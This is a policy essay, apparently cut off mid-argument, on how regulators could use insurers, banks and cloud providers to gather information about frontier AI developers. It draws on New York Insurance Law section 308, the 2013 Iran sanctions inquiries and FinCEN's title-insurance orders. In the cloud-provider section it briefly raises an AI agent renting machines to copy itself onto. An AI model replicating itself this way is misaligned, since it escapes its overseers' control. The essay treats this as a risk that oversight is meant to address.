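# Using cloud providers, insurers and banks to learn about frontier AI risk

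## What a sworn disclosure demand is and who must answer one

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, buy liability cover from insurers, hold accounts and borrow at banks, and rent processing power (compute) from cloud providers. Each of those firms keeps records of the dealings. An insurer has an application form and a policy, a bank has a loan file, and a cloud provider has invoices and usage logs. These firms therefore hold some of the information a public authority would like to have about an AI developer.

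A sworn disclosure demand matters most where a regulator has little or no authority to question an AI developer. The regulator may still have authority over a licensed intermediary, a firm that needs the regulator's permission to operate and that deals with the developer. It can demand sworn disclosure from that firm, which is a written answer that a named officer affirms as true under penalty of perjury. It can also demand itemised disclosure, in which the firm lists each policy, loan, customer or transaction separately instead of giving totals.

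New York has a short statute for sworn disclosure demands, section 308 of its Insurance Law. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises insurers and state-chartered banks, administers it. DFS also administers the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, so it has some oversight of AI developers. *New York opens AI office* (Beinsure, 2026) reports that the state has appointed Marc Gilman to oversee compliance with that act. But section 308 is older and applies to a different set of firms, and DFS has used it many times.

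### Section 308, phrase by phrase

*Special reports* (2014), as published by the New York State Senate, lets the superintendent (the head of DFS) send certain firms "any inquiry in relation to its transactions or condition or any matter connected therewith".

The firms are authorised insurers, rate service organisations (which compile the rates and loss data that insurers use), health maintenance organisations, and providers and intermediaries in life settlements, the trade in existing life policies. The superintendent may also write to their officers directly. The chapter's definitions, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Definitions of terms of general use in this chapter* (2023), limit "authorized insurer" to insurers with a New York licence or corporate charter in force. An "accredited reinsurer", which takes over part of another insurer's risk, is by definition an insurer without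 that authorisation. The insurers from which excess line brokers buy cover also lack it, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 2118* requires these brokers to take due care in choosing an "unauthorized insurer". The brokers themselves are licensed, but section 308 does not list them either. This leaves a gap for AI, since unusual risks tend to end up in the reinsurance and excess line markets.

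The word "its" limits the inquiry to the insurer's own transactions and condition, so an AI developer comes in only as a party to those transactions. If an insurer has sold a developer a liability policy, the limit, premium and exclusions are terms of a transaction, and the effect of a full payout on the insurer's reserves bears on its condition. The developer's answers on the application form, or a notice it sent after an incident, are plausibly matters "connected therewith". DFS could also ask about safety tests that the developer never showed the insurer, but the insurer could truthfully reply that it does not know, and nothing in the section expressly obliges it to find out. Courts would have to decide how much "connected therewith" covers.

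The addressee must then reply in writing, "promptly and truthfully", whether or not the reply is sworn. The superintendent can also require an affirmation and choose who signs it. The definition of "officer" includes the general counsel, the actuary and the comptroller, so DFS could direct a question about possible AI losses to the person who calculates them.

*Request for Special Report Pursuant to Insurance Law § 308* (2018) is a typical sworn disclosure demand. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) sent it in February 2018 to every insurer authorised to sell life, disability or long-term care insurance in the state. DFS asked for their underwriting guidelines on applicants who took medicine to prevent HIV infection, "detailed information" on any full or partial denial of an application on that ground, and any actuarial justification for those denials. A senior officer had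 to affirm each response under penalty of perjury within three weeks. The insurers also had to preserve all related records until further notice, and DFS reminded them that it could examine the records behind their answers.

### What a missing or false reply costs

The fine in section 308 is small and applies only to inquiries about health and accident insurance, health maintenance organisations and life settlements. A firm that fails to respond in good faith by a deadline of at least fifteen business days can be fined $500 a day, up to $7,500.

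The general penalties in section 109 apply to an inquiry about liability or cyber policies, the kinds most likely to involve an AI developer. Under the New York State Senate's *Penalties; civil actions* (2022), every violation of the Insurance Law is a misdemeanour unless it is a felony, and the superintendent may impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per offence for a wilful violation, after notice and a hearing. DFS can impose a somewhat heavier fine if it ties its question to the annual statement that insurers file on their finances. Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 307* sets that fine at up to $250 a day for wilfully leaving such an inquiry unanswered for thirty days, up to a total of $25,000, and even that is a small sum for a large insurer.

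Perjury is a different kind of threat because it falls on the person who signs. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 210.00*, an affirmation counts as an oath, and a person swears falsely by intentionally making a false statement without believing it to be true. That alone is perjury in the third degree, a class A misdemeanour with up to a year in jail, according to the New York Criminal Lawyer Blog's *Perjury in New York*. Second-degree perjury is a class E felony that carries up to four years in prison. Under the New York State Senate's text of *Perjury in the second degree*, the false statement must be material, the signer must intend to mislead a public servant, and the document must be one "for which an oath is required by law".

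Whether that last element is met is arguable. The Penal Law treats an oath as required by law when, under a statute or regulation, the document would have no legal effect without it. Section 308 allows an unsworn reply unless the superintendent asks for a sworn one. A prosecutor would argue that an unsworn reply no longer satisfies the statute once the superintendent has asked, while a defence lawyer would argue that the requirement then comes from the superintendent's letter rather than from a statute or regulation. An officer who knowingly signs a false answer faces a misdemeanour charge either way.

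### What swearing and itemising add

Requiring a sworn answer gives the named officer a personal reason to ask colleagues where each figure came from before signing. If the answer is unsworn, a false reply is the company's violation, and the company can treat the fine as an expense. But an officer commits perjury only by swearing to something they don't believe. An officer who sincerely repeats a wrong number from a bad database does not commit perjury, and neither does one who gives a vague but true answer to a vague question.

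Asking for itemised answers partly fixes that weakness, because a list entry is easier to check than a general description. DFS asked for both itemised and descriptive answers on the same day in May 2020, when it questioned insurers about COVID-19. According to Mayer Brown's *New York DFS Sends Two Section 308 Information Requests Related to COVID-19* (2020), life insurers had to supply statistics, such as how many products of each type they had issued in the first four months of the year. Insurers selling commercial liability policies had eight days to explain any exclusion they might use to refuse COVID-19 claims, any plan to add such exclusions, and any decision to stop offering products in New York to avoid the risk. By the same deadline, they also had to list the current policies whose pricing took account of possible COVID-like losses.

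That liability letter would need little redrafting beyond replacing COVID-19 with "losses caused by an AI system". The list matters more for AI than it did for the pandemic, because many insurers may cover the same developer. If five insurers each report $200 million of AI liability cover, the $1 billion total might be spread over hundreds of small software firms, or it might all protect a single developer. DFS needs itemised answers that name the policyholders to tell these cases apart and to see accumulation, where one event could make many separate policies pay out.

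A third check is to request supporting documents. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, has been drafting questions about insurers' use of AI, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that, in the version due for a vote in November 2026, examiners pair questions with requests for supporting documents so that they need not take management's descriptions at face value. Such requests catch honest mistakes that an oath misses. They also make more work for both sides, and the same draft narrowed the questions after more than twenty comment letters. The case for requiring sworn and itemised replies rests on incentives, and how much either requirement improves accuracy in practice is an open empirical question.

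Firms probably answer mainly to protect their licences, since the fines are trivial and perjury prosecutions need proof of a knowing lie. Section 308 does not mention revocation, but DFS can follow an unanswered letter with an examination. *Examinations; how conducted* (2014), published by the New York State Senate, makes an insurer's refusal to submit to an examination a ground for revoking its licence or declining to renew it. Even an insurer that keeps its licence will need the department's goodwill for rate approvals and the next examination. Firms without a licence don't have these reasons to answer.

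### How other instruments compare

A special report under section 308 is one of several ways for DFS to obtain information, and an examination is the most intrusive. According to Counsel Stack's *Examinations of insurers; when authorized or required* (2026), DFS can examine any insurer "doing or authorized to do" insurance business in New York, so an examination can cover firms that section 308 leaves out. Examiners may read relevant records of affiliated companies and question under oath anyone who has custody of them.

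A subpoena has the widest reach, at least on paper. *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records* (New York State Senate, 2014) lets the superintendent "examine any person under oath" and demand documents in an investigation or hearing, whether or not that person holds a licence. Anyone who refuses without just cause commits a misdemeanour. *N.Y. Banking Law Section 38* (Public.Law) provides a parallel power for banks, on any subject within the superintendent's duties under that law. Under *N.Y. Banking Law Section 646* (Public.Law), some licensees can also lose their licence for disobeying a subpoena.

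Data calls and surveys are harder to classify. A data call is a request for standardised figures from many insurers at once, and whether they must answer depends on the legal power used to issue it. For example, twelve states tried out the NAIC supplement in 2026, some within formal examinations and some as a standalone questionnaire, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance*. A single document can also contain both requests and requirements. In a May 2026 circular on disaster planning, DFS "requested" answers to a data survey but required insurers to file response plans and questionnaires, as AAIS reported in *New York Issues Disaster Preparedness Circular* (2026). ResourcePro's *New York DFS Raises the Bar on Catastrophe Readiness in 2026* (2026) adds that the required filings needed officer attestations under section 308.

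| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Is the answer under oath? | Does it stay confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special report (section 308) | Authorised insurers, a few other listed firms, and their officers | If the superintendent requires it | No rule in the section; the insurer must claim an exemption |
| Examination | Insurers doing or authorised to do business in the state; holders of relevant records | Examiners may question under oath | The superintendent may withhold the report for a time |
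| Subpoena | Any person, within an investigation or hearing | Testimony, yes | No rule in the section; general public-records law applies |
| Data call | Depends on the power behind it | Depends on the power behind it | Depends on the power behind it |
| Voluntary survey | Anyone willing to answer | Usually not | Whatever the regulator can promise within public-records law |

Confidentiality is a weak point of section 308. When DFS sent letters about cyber attacks to 31 large insurers in 2013, Mondaq's *Are You Doing Enough To Prevent Cyber Attacks?* advised the recipients to request exemption from the state's Freedom of Information Law, because section 308 has no confidentiality provision. In *Matter of Blue v New York State Dept. of Fin. Servs* (2024), a trial court in New York County restated that judges presume an agency's records to be open and that the agency must prove an exemption.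 DFS won the case, which concerned a merger-like deal between two health insurers, because a separate statute makes filings about insurance holding companies confidential. The judge did not decide whether the trade-secret exemption would have sufficed alone. An insurer replying under section 308 would probably have to rely on that exemption to protect information such as a list of its AI customers with their policy limits.

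By contrast, *Filing of report on examination* (2014), published by the New York State Senate, requires the superintendent to eventually file an examination report for public inspection, after giving the insurer a chance to be heard. The superintendent can withhold the report for as long as seems proper before filing it.

### Three meanings of "AI exposure"

A regulator that asks an insurer for its "AI exposure" could get back three accurate answers about quite different things.

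Loss exposure is the money that an insurer, lender or investor could lose if an AI developer or AI system causes harm or fails, such as the limit on a developer's liability policy. California has finalised a rule that requires insurers to assess how risks such as AI, climate change and cyber threats could affect their finances (Insurance Journal, *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers*, 2026).

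Dependence is a firm's reliance on a particular AI model or cloud provider to keep operating. An insurer that handles its claims with one vendor's model depends on that vendor even if it has never insured an AI company. Much of the NAIC supplement is about dependence. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, its questions cover how the insurer oversees third-party models and which models run inside its systems, including AI embedded in other products.

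Developer hazard is the danger in the model itself: its capabilities, its safeguards and the incidents it has caused. In May 2026 DFS issued an advisory warning the security chiefs of the firms it supervises about models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed (National Law Review, *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*). The advisory created no new legal duties. This hazard originates with developers, so a bank or insurer could tell DFS how it was preparing but not what an unreleased model can do.

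Section 308 covers the three meanings to different degrees. Loss exposure is clearly part of an insurer's transactions and condition. Dependence is arguably part of its condition, since an insurer that cannot process claims is in trouble. Developer hazard is covered only by the phrase about connected matters, and only to the extent that the insurer has learned something about it. A demand that doesn't distinguish between these meanings is likely to produce much sworn detail about chatbots in claims departments and little about frontier models.

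### Who holds a licence

Insurers that sell directly under New York authorisation are the clearest licensed intermediaries. Reinsurers and excess line insurers often are not licensed, though DFS can learn something about them from the authorised insurers and licensed brokers that do business with them. The 2020 letter to life insurers, for example, included a question about reinsurers' role in price changes. Banks need a charter, but DFS supervises only those chartered or licensed by New York, while federal agencies oversee national banks. An investment fund or its manager may have to register with a securities regulator, but that does not make it answerable to DFS.

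Cloud providers generally hold no operating licence, so no supervisor can threaten their right to do business if they ignore a letter. DFS might still subpoena one, but only as part of an investigation within its remit (the subjects and firms that its statutes put under its authority). Routine powers over cloud providers have to come from other laws. Export controls can attach conditions to the supply of advanced chips and computing. Competition authorities can order firms to produce information about their markets. Some emergency powers let a government compel reports from industry for national defence. Finally, financial-sector outsourcing rules let a supervisor ask a bank or insurer about the providers it relies on, and in some jurisdictions inspect those providers too.

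State insurance regulators are working on a version of that indirect approach through the NAIC, which is developing a framework for firms that supply insurers with data and models, including AI platform providers. Mondaq expects insurers to pass the resulting duties down to their vendors by contract. The framework would give regulators information about the services insurers buy, but it would mostly not cover a provider's largest AI customers or the training runs they carry out on its machines.

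## How regulators have used licensed firms to learn about other matters

In the summer of 2013 DFS questioned reinsurers around the world about customers who might be trading with Iran. DFS did not supervise those customers, and enforcing the sanctions on Iran was the federal government's job. The inquiry is therefore probably the closest precedent for asking insurers about an AI developer.

### The 2013 Iran letters

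President Obama signed the Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act in January 2013, and its insurance provisions took effect on 1 July. Under them, any company, foreign or American, that knowingly insured sanctioned trade with Iran could lose access to the US banking system. Pearson and Fusco explain in *Reinsurers Pressed for Compliance with Iran Sanctions* that the act covered Iran's energy, shipping and shipbuilding industries and sales of goods such as metals and coal, with exceptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid. The act also exempted insurers that had exercised due diligence in setting up and enforcing controls against insuring sanctioned trade, which gave every reinsurer a reason to document what it knew about its customers' trades.

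On 25 June, six days before the provisions took effect, DFS wrote to 20 reinsurers outside the United States, including Swiss Re, Lloyd's of London and Hannover Re. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, DFS had learned that three insurers had insured trades with Iran. It had also read press reports that the commodity traders Glencore Xstrata and Trafigura had supplied thousands of tons of alumina, the raw material for aluminium, to an Iranian firm that provided aluminium to the country's nuclear programme. Glencore had already said it broke no regulations, and Trafigura said it complied with the law.

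The reinsurers had until 15 July to answer. The legal blog InsureReinsure listed the main items that DFS wanted:

- every line of business, including those of parents and affiliates, that the new sanctions might affect;
- an explanation of their compliance procedures, with representative copies;
- how underwriters worked out whether a policy might cover a prohibited transaction, and how far they verified what the applicant told them;
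- what maritime policyholders had to disclose about each shipment, such as the port of origin and the nature of the goods;
- what rights they had to check a policyholder's description of its cargo, and how many times they had used those rights in the past three years;
- every claim they had refused under a sanctions clause, how they had learned of it, and whether they still insured the claimant;
- all policyholders they had identified as potentially doing business with Iran.

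DFS also asked for a copy of every policy issued to Glencore or Trafigura that would still be in force after 1 July, Insurance Journal reported. Each reinsurer had to describe its internal response to the press reports about the two traders, according to Mondaq.

Some of these questions were much harder to evade than others. A reinsurer could search its files for two named traders without having to decide which of their trades were illegal. The question about cargo checks required a number, and a reinsurer that had never checked a cargo would have had to admit it. But the request for Iran-linked policyholders covered only those the reinsurer had "identified", so one that had never looked could truthfully return an empty list.

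Many insurance policies contain clauses that let the insurer refuse any claim whose payment would breach sanctions, and DFS anticipated that the reinsurers would probably cite these in their defence. It told them that the clauses did not remove the risk, because insuring a prohibited trade might itself violate the act even if nobody made a claim.

### What obliged the reinsurers to answer

DFS probably did not require sworn replies to the June letter. Section 308 applies to authorised insurers, but the letter went to reinsurers that were only "certified". DFS certifies them under its Regulation 20, which covers reinsurance bought from unauthorised insurers. The law firms' summaries of the letter mention neither section 308 nor an affirmation, and Mondaq describes the letter as a request for "survey information".

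The reinsurers still had a financial reason to answer. A New York insurer that passes some of its risk to a reinsurer normally wants to subtract the reinsurer's share from its own liabilities. If the reinsurer is not authorised in New York, it generally has to post collateral before the insurer can do so. Certified reinsurers can post less, so a reinsurer that lost its certification would have to tie up more money to keep its New York customers. InsureReinsure concluded that DFS, which could not enforce the federal sanctions itself, planned to use alleged violations in deciding which reinsurers could stay certified.

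DFS gave solvency as its legal basis. It said it was studying the act to assess "the potential that a certified reinsurer may not be able to meet its obligations" to the insurers that had bought its cover. If a reinsurer covered an Iranian trade and the federal government found out, the government could cut the reinsurer off from American banks, and New York insurers could then not collect what it owed them. Each step is possible, but the argument depends on several of them, and Pearson and Fusco sound sceptical. They write that the jurisdiction for this "unusual effort" at enforcing federal law "purports to lie" in the state's power over the solvency and conduct of its insurance market.

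On 24 July, DFS used Circular Letter No. 6 to ask all accredited reinsurers writing business in New York the same questions, with replies due by 16 August, InsureReinsure reported. Section 308 did not bind them either, but DFS grants accreditation and can presumably withdraw it, so they were probably under similar pressure.

Other states have given their regulators clearer legal powers of this kind. Florida's rule for the reinsurers it certifies lists what they must file each year to stay certified. According to the law firm Colodny Fass, the rule also appears to let the regulator request any other information it needs to protect market stability and the solvency of the insurers that buy reinsurance from them. California's insurance department tried to make insurers sell their Iran-linked investments and failed. But according to InsureReinsure, it kept the power to publish the names of insurers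 holding such investments, and the state legislature let it refuse to count the investments as assets in the insurers' financial statements.

DFS's recent record with banks would also have made the June letter hard to ignore, whatever a reinsurer's lawyers thought of its legal basis. In August 2012 its superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's New York licence over money transfers for Iranian clients. The bank's share price fell 16 percent, and it paid the state $340 million to settle, according to Insurance Journal. Five days before the letter, New York announced that Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ would pay $250 million over payments involving Iran and other sanctioned countries. The bank had paid the federal sanctions office only $8.6 million in a related settlement, Mondaq reports.

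### What came of the inquiry

Lloyd's is a market in which many separate firms, called managing agents, run the underwriting. DFS's first letter prompted Lloyd's to investigate those firms' dealings. On 30 July Lloyd's told DFS that the market had contracts with Glencore and Trafigura. DFS wrote again on 27 August to ask for details of the internal investigation, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2013). An unnamed source told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Carrier Management, that DFS wanted the investigation's files.

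The inquiry's clearest success came from one letter, which led Lloyd's to search its own market and disclose that it did business with the two traders DFS had named. However, a contract with Glencore might have covered cargoes unrelated to Iran, and Lloyd's said throughout that it complied with all applicable sanctions.

By April 2014 DFS had turned to American insurers and was using a stronger tool, the subpoena. It subpoenaed Chubb, CNA Financial, Liberty Mutual and Navigators Group for information on their dealings with Glencore and its Iranian metals trade, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Subpoenas 4 Insurers in Iran Sanctions Probe* (2014). CNA said it was cooperating and was confident it had followed the law. Chubb said its policies excluded cover prohibited by sanctions laws. DFS had rejected much the same defence in its letter to the reinsurers ten months earlier.

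The press appears to have reported no further steps after the subpoenas. It is unclear whether DFS ever penalised an insurer or withdrew a reinsurer's certification as a result, or whether any trade with Iran stopped. The inquiry is good evidence that a regulator can get information about a third party this way, but weak evidence that the information changes what the third party does.

### Title insurers and all-cash house purchases

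A longer-running case comes from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports on possible money laundering. A criminal can keep their name out of property records by buying a house through a shell company. If the company takes out a mortgage, the bank has to check who is behind it. But the reporting rules did not cover purchases made without a loan, as JD Supra explained when FinCEN acted against such purchases in 2016.

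FinCEN questioned title insurers, which protect buyers and lenders against defects in the ownership of a property. It chose them because the vast majority of property sales involve title insurance. FinCEN said publicly that it was not accusing the insurers of anything.

The first orders, in January 2016, went to certain title insurers and covered purchases in Manhattan and Miami-Dade County. The price threshold in Manhattan was initially $3 million (Orrick, 2017). That July, FinCEN extended the orders to all title insurers and to six metropolitan areas, according to JD Supra. The orders did not cover purchases paid for by wire transfer, an obvious way to buy an expensive house, until August 2017, when FinCEN added them after Congress changed the underlying law, according to *FinCEN Extends and Expands Money Laundering Prevention Effort, Adds Wire Transfers* (2017) from ALTA, the title insurers'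 trade association.

By the time of FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Covering TITLE INSURANCE COMPANY* (2025), the last in the series, the orders covered areas in thirteen states and the District of Columbia. The threshold had come down to $300,000 almost everywhere and to $50,000 in Baltimore. Within 30 days of each closing, the insurer had to report:

- the company buying the property;
- the individual primarily responsible for representing that company;
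- every person who directly or indirectly owned 25% or more of it;
- the closing date, the total price and the method of payment;
- the address and price of each property.

The insurer also had to copy a passport, driver's licence or similar document for the representative and each owner, and keep its records for five years. FinCEN's order exempted companies listed on a US stock exchange. It did not require an oath, but the insurer and its officers, employees and agents could face civil or criminal penalties for violating it.

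The ownership test was easy to apply but easy to avoid. If five people each owned 20% of a company, none counted as an owner under the order, and the insurer had to name only the representative.

FinCEN's power to issue these orders did not depend on a licence. The statute behind them lets FinCEN's director impose extra reporting on financial institutions and on any "nonfinancial trade or business" in a geographic area, if there are reasonable grounds to think this is needed to enforce the money-laundering laws. The case differs from the Iran inquiry, in which DFS relied on a licence that it could revoke. It is also more relevant to cloud providers, which generally have no licence.

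In February 2017 FinCEN reported that about 30% of the purchases covered by the orders involved an owner or representative who had already been the subject of a suspicious activity report. Banks and other financial firms file these reports when they suspect a customer of breaking the law. FinCEN said the orders were producing "valuable data" for law enforcement.

The 30% figure is hard to interpret. A suspicious activity report records only a suspicion, and many of the people named in one have presumably done nothing wrong. FinCEN also gave no comparable figure for other buyers of expensive homes, so its announcement does not show how unusual these buyers were. The figure does show the value of having a second source. FinCEN would have learned little from a list of house buyers alone, but it could compare the names with those in the reports it already held from banks.

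### Why the permanent rule failed in court

FinCEN then tried to make the reporting permanent. In 2024 it finalised a nationwide rule with no price threshold, covering homes transferred to companies and trusts without a loan from a lender subject to anti-money-laundering rules. Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates FinCEN Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* puts the likely number of reports at 800,000 to 850,000 a year and first-year compliance costs at $428 million to $690 million. The rule also required more detail, including, according to the law firm Katten, the seller's name and taxpayer number, and the name of the financial institution and the account number behind the payment.

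Reporting began on 1 March 2026 but ended on 19 March, when a Texas court set the rule aside nationwide in *Flowers Title Companies v. Bessent*. Courts had already rejected two other challenges. A federal court in Florida ruled against the title insurance group Fidelity National Financial in February, and another Texas court rejected an argument that the rule exceeded Congress's power over interstate commerce.

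The Florida court and the *Flowers* court disagreed about the phrase "any suspicious transaction". FinCEN based the permanent rule mainly on its power to require reports of such transactions, while the temporary orders rested on a statute that allows short-term reporting, as the law firm CSH Law points out. The Florida judge held that a whole category of transactions could be suspicious and that FinCEN could rely on its experience with the temporary orders to say so. The *Flowers* judge held that FinCEN had to show that the category tends to make people believe something is wrong. He noted that people often buy homes without a loan to avoid paying interest, and that many hold property through a company or trust for ordinary tax and liability reasons.

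By then FinCEN could link 42% of the purchases covered by the orders to suspicious activity reports, but the judge discounted this figure because the purchases came from areas that FinCEN had selected. Mondaq reports that he did not think it could justify a nationwide rule with no price threshold. His objection seems statistically sound, because a high rate of matches among multimillion-dollar apartments in Manhattan is weak evidence about a family trust buying a cheap house in Ohio.

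FinCEN appealed on 11 May 2026 (Gesang, Raymond and Graham, *FinCEN Residential Real Estate Rule Is on Hold*, 2026), and the case appears to be still pending. The National Association of Realtors says that even if FinCEN wins, nobody will have to report purchases made while the court's order was in force. FinCEN's last temporary order expired on 28 February, just before reporting under the permanent rule began. In April Katten wrote that FinCEN was widely expected to issue new temporary orders in the meantime, but there is no sign that it has. FinCEN therefore seems to have lost, at least for now, a source of information it had used for ten years.

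Courts can also block reporting requirements that apply to only a few firms. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Block On FinCEN Border Cash Reporting Reqs* reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary block on special reporting by cash-moving businesses along the south-west border, agreeing that one of them would probably suffer irreparable harm. In such cases, the effect on each firm matters more than the number of firms covered.

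Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a rule about frontier AI would cover far fewer transactions than the housing rule, and its burden would be easier to defend. But good results from temporary orders to a few cloud providers or insurers would not necessarily give a regulator the authority to make a permanent rule.

### A routine use of section 308

Most uses of these powers are far more routine. On 13 May 2020, DFS sent life insurers a letter that asked about COVID-19 and also questioned those with accelerated or algorithmic underwriting programmes, which can use outside consumer data to supplement medical information about an applicant. According to Mayer Brown, these insurers had to list the policies for which they used outside data, describe the data and how they obtained it, and explain what they told applicants and what an applicant could do about an adverse decision.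 They had until 29 May to answer, ten days longer than for the general questions.

Most of the questions resembled those in an earlier DFS survey, which had led to a January 2019 circular on the use of such data. DFS could reuse them because they asked about insurers' own decisions, which insurers could describe without investigating anyone else. Questions about how insurers use AI models today would be about as easy to answer, but the answers would mostly show how much insurers depend on the models rather than the hazards arising from their developers.

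### Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI

In both the Iran inquiry and the housing orders, the regulator asked about discrete transactions that the intermediary already recorded. A reinsurer has a file for each policy, and a title insurer has one for each closing. Frontier AI partly fits this pattern. Liability policies, loans and cloud contracts are discrete transactions, and DFS could ask an insurer for every policy it has issued to a given developer, as it did for Glencore. But the finished model's capabilities are not a transaction, and a training run is harder to isolate in a cloud provider's records because it can last for months and the customer may be doing other work on the same machines.

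The housing orders show that a regulator can make an intermediary collect new information. Title insurers had to find out who owned the entity buying a home, and a passport was enough to prove an owner's identity. No similar document would show an insurer whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The insurer would have to run tests itself or judge the developer's tests, and few insurers could do either well.

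Clear questions are easier to adapt to frontier AI. FinCEN used a 25% ownership test, and DFS named two traders. DFS could likewise name the developers that interest it, instead of asking insurers which customers have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which insurers usually cannot check. Even the question about cargo checks has a fairly direct equivalent, which is to ask insurers what rights they have to inspect the developer's safety tests and how many times they have used them. If many insurers answered "never", the regulator would learn how much weight to give their views on safety.

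But naming a company can harm it. Reuters and Bloomberg both obtained copies of the June 2013 letter within a week, and the two traders had to answer questions from the press before DFS had established anything about them. A developer named in a similar letter might find it harder to buy insurance, whatever the recipients replied.

Under the Iran act, a reinsurer could be punished for covering trade the act targeted, so it was risky for a reinsurer not to know what its customers were doing. The biggest difference with frontier AI is that no comparable US law punishes an insurer or a bank for dealing with a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. One way around this is for a regulator to create the duty to find out by order, as FinCEN did, but FinCEN could do that only because Congress had given it the power.

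Without such a law, DFS would have to justify its questions on solvency grounds, as it did in 2013. This argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because a large enough claim would threaten an insurer directly, without the federal government having to punish anyone first. But it justifies questions only in proportion to the money an insurer could lose. If an insurer had sold a $5 million policy to the developer of a very dangerous model, DFS would struggle to justify detailed questions about that model, because the insurer would have little money at risk.

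Finally, both regulators could check the answers against other information. Before DFS wrote to the reinsurers, it had learned that three insurers had covered trade with Iran, and FinCEN had the banks' reports. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be the notices that developers send their insurers after an incident. If DFS also received incident reports directly from developers, it could compare the two and ask about any incident that a developer had reported to its insurer but not to the state.

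## The case for asking cloud providers

Insurers and banks learn about a frontier model mainly from what its developer tells them. A cloud provider runs the machines on which the developer trains the model, so it has its own records of the training. Those records begin months before the developer has a finished model to insure.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government use these records through a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. KYC rules require a firm to establish who its customers are and, in some versions, what they do with its service. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that providers could also check what their customers tell the government and cut off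 customers who break the law.

### Why start with compute

Training a model with more compute typically makes it more capable, so the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities are usually the ones trained with the most compute. According to Egan and Heim, the compute used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than chips had become cheaper. Most developers could not afford to build their own data centres, so they rented machines, mostly from American firms. A government looking for frontier developers could start with a short list of providers.

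Heim and colleagues also argue that cloud providers' records would make the government's information more reliable by adding a second source. Governments mostly depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and those companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Heim and colleagues present using these records as a complement to rules for developers. They expect the burden to be small because it would fall only on customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

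Providers also have more control than chip sellers, who cannot recall a chip after exporting it. A provider can see how much compute a customer is using and cut it off. Egan and Heim were partly concerned with China, whose companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips but could rent time on them. No law required American providers to verify their customers' identities. They thought a complete ban on such rentals would reduce American providers' market share and push China towards its own chips, so they preferred monitoring with targeted limits.

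Heim and colleagues divide the work of a provider into four roles:

- security, which means protecting models and data from theft;
- record keeping, which means noting who used how much compute;
- verification, which means confirming a customer's identity and some of its claims, such as whether a training run passed a legal threshold;
- enforcement, which means refusing compute to customers who lack a required licence.

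A sworn disclosure demand would rely on providers' record keeping and verification. Egan and Heim proposed that providers report to the Commerce Department only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. They also wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity, partly to stop an AI agent from renting machines to copy itself onto.

Heim and colleagues point to precedents in airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people, and in banks, which have duties against money laundering. Cloud providers themselves already have to report child sexual abuse material. The comparison with banks is loose, though, because a bank's own ledger contains the suspicious transfers, while a cloud provider normally does not read the code and data that make a developer's model dangerous.

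### What a provider sees without reading customers' data

Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can probably tell what type of work a customer is doing, such as training a large model, and how much compute the work has used, mostly from information it already has. Four kinds of record are useful for this.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | The customer's legal name and who pays | Who will use the model, and sometimes who owns the customer |
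| Chip-hours | The most operations the customer could have performed | How efficiently the customer used the chips |
| Network layout | Whether thousands of chips were working as one machine | Whether they trained one model or several |
| Power use over time | Whether the work ran steadily or rose and fell with demand | What the model learned |

The network and power records can help distinguish training a large model from serving one to the public. In training, developers spread the model over thousands of chips, and each chip does its share of a step, exchanges results with the others, and then starts the next step. This needs very fast links between the chips and keeps nearly all of them busy for weeks. When a company serves a finished model, much smaller groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load follows the users' working day.

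A customer could try to disguise this pattern to hide a training run, and Heim and colleagues list robustness to such evasion among the unsolved problems. Ordinary changes in how developers train models also make the pattern harder to recognize. In reinforcement learning, which accounts for a larger share of training than it did in 2023, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. Producing the attempts looks much like serving users. A provider that counted only computing that fits the traditional pattern could miss much of the training, so total chip-hours are the safer measure.

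None of these records shows what the model is for, what it can do, or what safeguards it has. The bill for a model that predicts the weather could be identical to the bill for one that finds flaws in banking software. Heim and colleagues say that a provider currently needs direct access to the customer's code and data to verify even the type of training data, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let a customer prove specific facts about a workload without revealing the rest, but it needs further research.

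A provider could ask its customers about purpose and safety, but it would then be repeating their answers, as an insurer repeats what is on an application form. Reading the customer's files would give better evidence, but federal privacy law, particularly the Stored Communications Act, limits what some providers may disclose. A provider can therefore help assess developer hazard (the danger in the model itself) mainly by independently measuring the amount of compute, which is a rough proxy for that hazard.

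### From chip-hours to operations

Cloud providers usually bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim note that providers can convert chip-hours into total operations. For example, a provider can easily calculate how many hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, add up to 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under New York law.

US export rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives 15,832 for the H100. The rest is arithmetic:

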